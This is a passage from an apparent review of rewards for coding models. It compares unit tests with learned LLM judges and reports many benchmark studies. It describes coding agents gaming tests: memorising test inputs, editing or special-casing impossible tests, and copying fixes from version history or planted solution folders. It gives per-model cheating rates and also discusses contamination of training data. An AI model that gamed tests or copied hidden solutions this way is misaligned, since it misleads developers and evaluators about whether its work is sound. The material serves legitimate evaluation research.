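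The researchers also gave the model 200 programs with no bugs. It left 30.8% of them unchanged before training but only 20.5% by the end. Developers reviewing each change would generally prefer smaller edits, and they wouldn't want a working program altered at all. The training set contained no correct programs, and including some might have prevented these unnecessary changes. The experiment used only one small model, but it isolates the effect of the test reward, which studies of finished commercial models can't do.

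An agent can also optimise against tests without training, by revising its code until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests added no new requirements but combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query.

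Nearly all the agents' final programs passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

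Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly reward hacking. But an agent can also get a large gap by building each feature without gaming the tests and then failing to make the features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary mistakes. Both kinds of failure are still equally misleading to someone who judges the code by its visible pass rate.

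### Tests that no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires the wrong output, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so an agent that passes must have broken its instructions.

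GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others wrote code that handled the tested inputs differently from other inputs or interfered with how the tests compared results.

These rates show what a model does when honest work can't succeed. They don't measure the share of its ordinary passes that are false. Real tests can create a similar situation, though. The audits of SWE-bench found that many tests have requirements the task never states, and a model in training gets no reward for a valid answer that fails them.

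The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one. The strict wording did not significantly change its results on the original tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it was given a way to flag a faulty task and stop, though this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

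In August 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which passed between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. These rates aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 figures, because the wording matters so much, but they give no sign that newer models had stopped gaming the tests. The same four models gamed at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another benchmark of this behaviour in programming. A model's "cheating" rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

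Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent given contradictory tests may repair one it believes is broken and tell the user, which is reasonable help. Such repairs still violated ImpossibleBench's instructions, but many developers would mind them much less than code written to pass the tests by cheating.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

A model can also pass without solving the task if it can find the original solution, and this has affected published scores. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to review passing attempts on several benchmarks, including the original SWE-Bench Pro. They counted a violation only when the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it did so intentionally, and that this affected the grade. Agents most often used the project's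 version history, which sometimes still contained the developers' fix.

| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rates rose steeply from one generation to the next and then fell even faster. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or to version histories, so the table can't show how much of this change came from the models themselves. Still, the rates help explain how the top score on SWE-Bench Pro climbed so fast, and how models passed tasks on which a valid answer would normally fail.

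Of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 passed, Fable 5.1 passed 36. On 12 of the other 13, Fable 5 had a confirmed violation and so had not earned its pass. A leaderboard based on these tasks would still have ranked Fable 5.1, the more honest model, lower.

Other tests suggest that the improvement is uneven. In the software category of CheatBench, an agent must fix an issue in a project whose history contains the solution, and looking for that solution counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never cheated, while Kimi K3 cheated on 53% of tasks and the worst of the nine agents on 68%. But GPT-6 Sol's average cheating rate across all ten categories, most of them unrelated to programming, was 72%. Its developers may have trained it not to take this particular shortcut without changing its general tendency to cheat.

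Roth and colleagues put a folder containing the solution and the grading tests in each of 89 programming tasks and recorded whether agents opened the files. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. Those rates are hard to interpret because a note in the folder described the contents without forbidding anyone to read them, and Claude Opus 5 told the user in one final report that it had read them. When the instructions warned against unintended solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose to 59.8%. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, where an honest pass is less likely. Similarly, in the selection formula, false passes make up a larger share of all passes as p falls.

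*ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild whole programs, gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges found cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT-5 mini's.

All these rates describe finished models, which developers have trained in many ways at once, so they don't establish that test rewards caused the behaviour. Users wouldn't always object to it either, since someone who wants a bug fixed may be delighted with a copy of the project's official fix. But a pass earned by copying can't show how the model will do on a new bug that nobody has fixed yet, which is mainly what people want to learn from a benchmark score.

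### Benchmark answers in the training data

A model may also have seen the solution during training, and Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because of this risk. Such exposure raises the pass rate on the published tasks without making the model better at new ones, much as when an agent looks up the fix.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

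OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solution to each task and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the solution. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the developers had added when given a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including its line numbers, from only the task's identifier.

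This is strong evidence that the models had seen those solutions. OpenAI also reports evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but does not say how many points this added to any model's score.

A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), compared models' performance on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most and least similar to their training data. Models did better on the most similar problems, with a gap of between 32% and 62.5%. Training on the test problems may not explain the whole gap, because common kinds of problem appear more often in training data and may also be easier.

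### How far hidden, fresh and stronger tests help

Defenders of test-based scoring can reply, with good evidence, that these are failures of particular tests and that better ones would restore the link. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. Performance on the original benchmark also fell, because agents also use tests legitimately to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on the original benchmark and stopped the most common way that models such as Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, though other ways remained possible.

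Fresh tasks help with contamination. LiveCodeBench records when each problem was published, so evaluators can score a model on problems published after its training data ends. Newer benchmarks also start out cleaner. In February 2026, OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from SWE-Bench Pro. But this advantage doesn't last. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it noted beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

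Repairing a benchmark can also work. In three case studies, Luo and colleagues closed the routes to the solution and ran new attempts. None of the agents reached the protected information, and the reviewers judged every new pass legitimate. One earlier repair had blocked the route an agent was known to have used but left another route to the same information open, so showing that the old exploit no longer worked was not enough to show that the problem was fixed.

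Stronger tests can lower f, the false-pass rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a contest-style problem where extra tests cut this rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions, all of which the original tests had accepted. With these figures in the selection formula, the share of passing answers that are right rises from 55% to 87% for a model that is right 20% of the time. Losing correct solutions matters little for selection, since drawing a few more samples makes up for it. It does more harm in training, because each rejection teaches the model to avoid a solution that works.

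The source of the extra tests matters as much as their number. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs likely to expose differences between candidate programs. The agent caught a wrong program that had passed a benchmark's official tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines the case where a model writes both the programs and the tests from the same false assumption about the task. With 64 candidate programs to choose from, adding more tests did little to stop wrong programs from being chosen over right ones.

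## Whether learned judges track preferences better than tests

The main alternative to running tests is a learned judge, a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. Its judgements can reflect qualities that tests don't measure, such as clear names or an attractive page, and it doesn't need a test suite. But it can be wrong about whether the code works, which tests check directly. Most studies compare judges with either people or tests, and few compare all three on the same answers.

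### Kinds of judge

A reward model trained on preferences learns from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. People can supply these pairs, but *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce them automatically, used to train a family of judges called CodeFavor. Some pairs were versions of a program before and after a programmer's change, with the later version marked as better because changes usually improve code. For the rest, a stronger model criticised and rewrote a weaker model's answers. A CodeFavor judge receives a request, two programs and a criterion such as security, and picks one of the programs.

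A reward model trained on test outcomes learns to predict whether an answer passes. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained one on complete records of coding agents' attempts, each labelled by whether the patch passed the tests. The model answers YES or NO, and its score is

r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

where P is the probability the model gives to each word. If it gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a judge trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the test result and −1 when it doesn't. Judges like these learn what good code is from the tests, so they can also learn the tests' systematic errors.

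An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that follows grading instructions, usually without special training. It may receive only the code, or also the program's output, such as text, error messages and screenshots. Getting the output requires running the code in a sandbox, but nobody has to write tests.

### BigCodeReward

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeReward from the 4,731 votes used to rank the models in BigCodeArena. For each vote, a judge received all the user's requests in the conversation and each model's final answer. The judge chose A, B or tie, and votes that rejected both answers counted as ties. The researchers tested 15 models as judges, both with and without showing them the programs' output. The table shows how often seven of them matched the vote.

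| Judge | Code only (%) | Code and output (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3 | 64.5 | +6.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | +5.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | −10.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2 | 46.2 | +2.0 |

Output raised the scores of 13 of the 15 judges by 1.7 to 9.2 points. With this many votes, the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points, so most of these gains are clearly real. Newer or larger models weren't reliably better judges. GPT-4o mini did slightly better than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude Sonnet 4.

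The next table averages the changes by task type over the 13 judges that improved, and shows InternVL3-78B separately.

| Task type | Average change, 13 judges (points) | Change, InternVL3-78B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | +13.7 | −10.5 |
| Scientific computing | +6.9 | −8.2 |
| Problem solving | +6.8 | +3.8 |
| Games | +5.4 | −13.0 |
| Web design | +3.4 | −17.1 |
| Creative coding | +2.9 | −20.5 |

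Diagrams gained by far the most, plausibly because it is hard to tell from the code what a diagram will look like, but they are only about 3% of requests, so this figure comes from roughly 150 votes. Zhuo and colleagues write that games also gained most and problem solving less, but their figures show problem solving gaining more than games. InternVL3-78B lost accuracy on everything except problem solving, where the output is probably mostly text. It may therefore have had trouble with the screenshots, and a judge that can accept images doesn't necessarily use them well.

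A judge that picked one of the three answers at random would match a third of the votes, but a third is probably too low a baseline. The two experts who rechecked some of the votes matched 80.4% and 86.0% of them, when chance alone would have given about half. The best judge is 49% of the way from chance to perfect agreement if chance is set at a third, but only 32% if it is set at a half. The two experts were at 61% and 72% on the second measure.

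The judges had some disadvantages. The experts could use each program for several minutes, but the judges received only screenshots of its initial state, which could not show whether a button worked. The judges also had instructions to put complete and accurate implementation of the request first, but voters may have had other priorities.

### AutoCodeArena

Zhuo and colleagues also used a judge to rank newer models without collecting more votes. Their benchmark, AutoCodeArena, has 600 requests chosen to match the mix of topics in BigCodeArena. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares each model's answer with one from GPT-4.1, given the code and output of both programs, and picks the winner. Among the 2025 models, GPT-5 came first, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second.

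Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched only 62.2% of the votes in BigCodeReward. A ranking can still be right despite many wrong verdicts if the judge is about equally accurate for every model, but that might not be true here. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking in case it favoured its own answers, but it could also favour other Claude models because their style is similar.

### The missing comparison

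BigCodeReward cannot show whether learned judges or tests follow preferences better, because it doesn't run unit tests on the answers people voted on. The correlation of 0.43 between BigCodeArena and BigCodeBench doesn't answer the question either, since it compares rankings of ten models on different tasks, whereas BigCodeReward scores judges on individual choices.

A direct comparison of tests and LLM judges would start with pairs of answers that people had voted on. Programmers who had not seen the answers would write tests for each request. The program that passed more tests would win, and equal numbers would count as a tie. LLM judges would assess the same pairs, with and without the programs' output, and a second group of developers would vote on them to show how much agreement is possible. If exactly one of the two methods matched the vote on 40% of pairs, about 1,250 pairs would give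 an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy.

The result is hard to predict because tests leave many pairs tied. Suppose voters always pick a side, and the tests separate 40% of the pairs and match the vote on 90% of those. If a coin toss decided the rest, the tests would match 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of the votes, the same as the best judge in BigCodeReward. The choice of requests would also matter, because games and web pages are hard to write tests for and leaving them out would favour the tests.

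Even this experiment would cover only answers that models ordinarily write. To learn which signal holds up better in training, researchers could train one copy of a model on each signal and have developers compare the results without knowing which copy produced which.

### Correctness, efficiency and security

Liu and colleagues did compare people and models on the same pairs and, as mentioned earlier, found people less accurate on efficiency and security. The pairs in their benchmark, CodePrefBench, have labels from four sources:

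- For 660 pairs, the thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ had shown that one program was wrong.
- For 352 pairs, a count of processor instructions showed which program was faster.
- For 207 pairs, a static analyser had found a security flaw in one program, and GPT-4o had repaired it to make the other.
- For 145 pairs, three developers had voted on which program they would use, without conflicting votes.

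The majority vote of three other developers would be an ideal comparison for the last group, but the study has human accuracy only for the first three groups. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Correctness (%) | Efficiency (%) | Security (%) | Developers' choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 84.9 | 74.9 | 59.7 | n/a |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 68.3 |
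| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8 | 81.2 | 99.5 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8 | 79.9 | 98.1 | 64.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B with CodeFavor training | 58.8 | 77.8 | 96.6 | 66.9 |

The developers scored low on security mainly because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and each of those answers counted as half right. When they chose one program as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time. A judge could help by pointing out the flaws they missed.

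People were far better than the models at judging correctness. They could test the programs, while the models only read them, so running the code may explain part of the gap. The choice of pairs may also have affected the results, because every correct program was written by a person and every wrong one by a model, so a judge that preferred model-written code would score badly. On security, by contrast, a judge could do well by recognising GPT-4o's repairs. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably find more of the bugs.

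CodeFavor training greatly improved Mistral Nemo's judgement of efficiency and security, but barely changed how often it matched developers' choices. With 145 pairs, the standard error on agreement with developers is about four points, too large to rank the judges. Some of these pairs answer tasks from BigCodeBench's Hard set, which already has unit tests. Running those tests on the pairs would be an easy pilot for the missing comparison between tests and learned judges.

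Learned judges can also respond to features that don't affect how code runs. When Liu and colleagues left comments in the programs, two of their trained judges became worse at identifying the correct one, with accuracy falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that good-looking comments can make faulty code seem right. Comments don't affect unit-test results, but a model trained to score well with such a judge might learn to write comments that make its code seem correct.

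The same two judges also did worse on security when their instructions stated no criterion, falling from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9%. A judge may therefore miss a flaw that it could find if told to look for it.

### Predicting test results without running the tests

Some researchers use a model to predict test results. This avoids running the code in a sandbox, but the predictions have the same limits as the tests, plus the model's errors.

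Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, present a training method that splits a program into functions and tests each one separately, so that one faulty function doesn't count against the sound ones. The tests were good at locating faults. Replacing the functions that failed their tests with correct versions repaired 74.9% of the failed programs, while replacing the same number of functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

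The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 mini each function and its tests, and asked whether the function would pass. It predicted the result correctly for 73.2% of the 88,469 functions. It was right about 94.1% of the functions that failed, but only 52.2% of those that passed.

The 73.2% agreement is also inflated, because the sample contained about as many failing functions as passing ones. In the training data, passing functions were about 2.5 times as common as failing ones. At that ratio, agreement would be about 64%, and more than half of the functions the judge rejected would pass.

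Training on the judge's labels produced a worse model. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct.

| Training labels | BigCodeBench Hard (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Whole-program test results | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Whole-program and function test results | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Whole-program test results and GPT-5.4 mini's function labels | 9.5 | 11.2 |

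On BigCodeBench Hard, the last two rows differ by only five of the 148 tasks. But there is also a drop on LiveCodeBench, and the judge's bias against working functions is a good reason to expect one. The study used a small judge for a job that a computer can do exactly, so it is strong evidence for running tests that already exist. It provides little evidence about how well a judge would predict which program a developer prefers.

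*RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the quality of tests. Its model reads source code, the existing tests and one new test. It predicts whether the tests will still run, whether the new one will cover more of the code, and whether it will catch more of the small bugs a tool has deliberately inserted. The best version had an average F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives that the model finds. On separate, more recent projects, the scores for the three predictions ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 across Java, Python and Go.

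The averages hid some large errors. RM-RF predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests would be useful, close to the true 36%. But it predicted 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it predicted 27% overall, but only 8% were useful. These errors make RM-RF risky to use for accepting or rejecting individual tests, though it could help decide which ones to run first. Bruches and colleagues have not yet tried it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

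*SWE-World* (2026) describes a reward model that reads a patch and its tests, writes a simulated test report, then passes or fails the patch. One predicted failure is enough to reject the patch. If a patch has 20 tests and the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly predicting a failure on each, it would reject a correct patch about a third of the time.

### Choosing and training with a learned judge

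When the real tests are unavailable, judges trained on test outcomes can be more useful than model-written tests. Shum and colleagues had coding agents attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 32 times and compared ways of choosing one attempt. With Qwen3-Coder-Max, a single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks. Choosing an attempt using model-written tests raised this to 67.6%, while choosing with SWE-RM, a trained judge, raised it to 74.6%. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the figures were 51.6%, 54.6% and 62.0%.

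A learned judge can be better than tests at choosing an answer, at least when another model wrote the tests. But the benchmark's hidden tests determined which choices counted as right, so this doesn't show that developers would prefer the judge's choices.

A learned judge that is good at selecting among attempts can still be a bad reward for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues found two judges that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was steady with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses the scores of all the attempts.

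They recommend two further measurements. The first is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two judges differed by 0.095 on this. The second is calibration, meaning how closely scores match actual success rates. If attempts that score 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, training will reinforce many failures as though they were near-certain successes. The usual measure sorts attempts into groups with similar scores and computes

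ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success rate_b − average score_b|

where n_b is the number of attempts in group b and n is the total. Zero is perfect. The better judge's error was about a third of the other's. More training data helped a great deal: with 500 examples the error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

### Combining judges with tests

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* advises developers not to add test results and a judge's score in a way that lets a high score make up for failed tests. With equal weights, for example, a broken program that the judge scores 1 would earn 0.5, the same as a working program that it scores 0. The survey suggests using test results to filter or limit the judge's influence, as in AceCoder and Posterior-GRPO. Posterior-GRPO counts the preference score only when the code runs successfully.

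Shum and colleagues used a looser version, in which an attempt earns 1 plus the judge's score if it passes the tests, the score alone if it fails, and the score minus 0.5 if the agent never finishes. Passing attempts therefore never earn less than failing ones. Failing attempts can still earn different scores, so the model can learn even from a group in which every attempt fails.

On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with tests alone. The table shows results on four other benchmarks.

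| Benchmark | Tests and judge (%) | Judge alone (%) | Tests alone (%) | Poorly calibrated judge alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward beats tests alone by only 1.5 to 3 points, but it does so on all five benchmarks. The poorly calibrated judge hurt results far more than the good one improved them. These gains were again measured by automatic checks, not by developers' preferences.

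In another combination, a model writes the tests and a computer runs them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model were about as good a training reward for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the original tests. That makes training possible on tasks that have no tests.

Rubrics, or written lists of criteria, give a judge more specific questions to answer. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model score patches against each task's requirements without running them. On 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the scores separated the two with an average AUC of 0.826. Ranking coding systems by the rubric scores of their failed patches alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by tasks solved (rank correlation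 0.968). The failed patches of better systems evidently met more of the requirements, which a pass-or-fail score can't show.

In some disagreements, the tests didn't match the task, so the rubric may have been the better guide. In others, the rubric missed a defect that stopped the code from running, or its criteria were wrong. The work comes from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software development.

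Rubrics can also change what people prefer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that human evaluators of web pages agreed more often when they used a good rubric, partly because they became less inclined to choose pages that looked impressive but didn't work. It also notes that a judge can't reliably check features such as form validation by reading code. A combined reward could use tests for those features and the judge for appearance.

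### What a judgement costs

Liu and colleagues estimated that getting three developers' opinions on one pair of programs cost $6.10. The estimate assumes 7.8 minutes per developer at California's minimum wage, so experienced programmers would cost much more. Using Llama 3.1 405B as the judge cost about a hundredth as much, and using a CodeFavor judge built on Mistral Nemo cost about 1/120,000 as much.

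At these prices, one comparison for each of the 786,432 answers in one of the training runs on pass-rate rewards would cost about $4.8 million with people, $48,000 with the large model and $40 with the small one. Prices have changed since 2024, but the differences show why a developer might train a small judge instead of prompting a large one.

Whether a judge takes less time and computing than tests depends on the job. Running an existing unit test on a short function takes almost no time or computing. Building whole projects and inserting bugs to check their tests took Bruches and colleagues several days, while a 22-billion-parameter model made its predictions in under three hours. Judging an agent's work takes more computing than judging a short function, because the record of an attempt can be very long. SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of attempts with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and scoring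 them all required a limit of 256,000.
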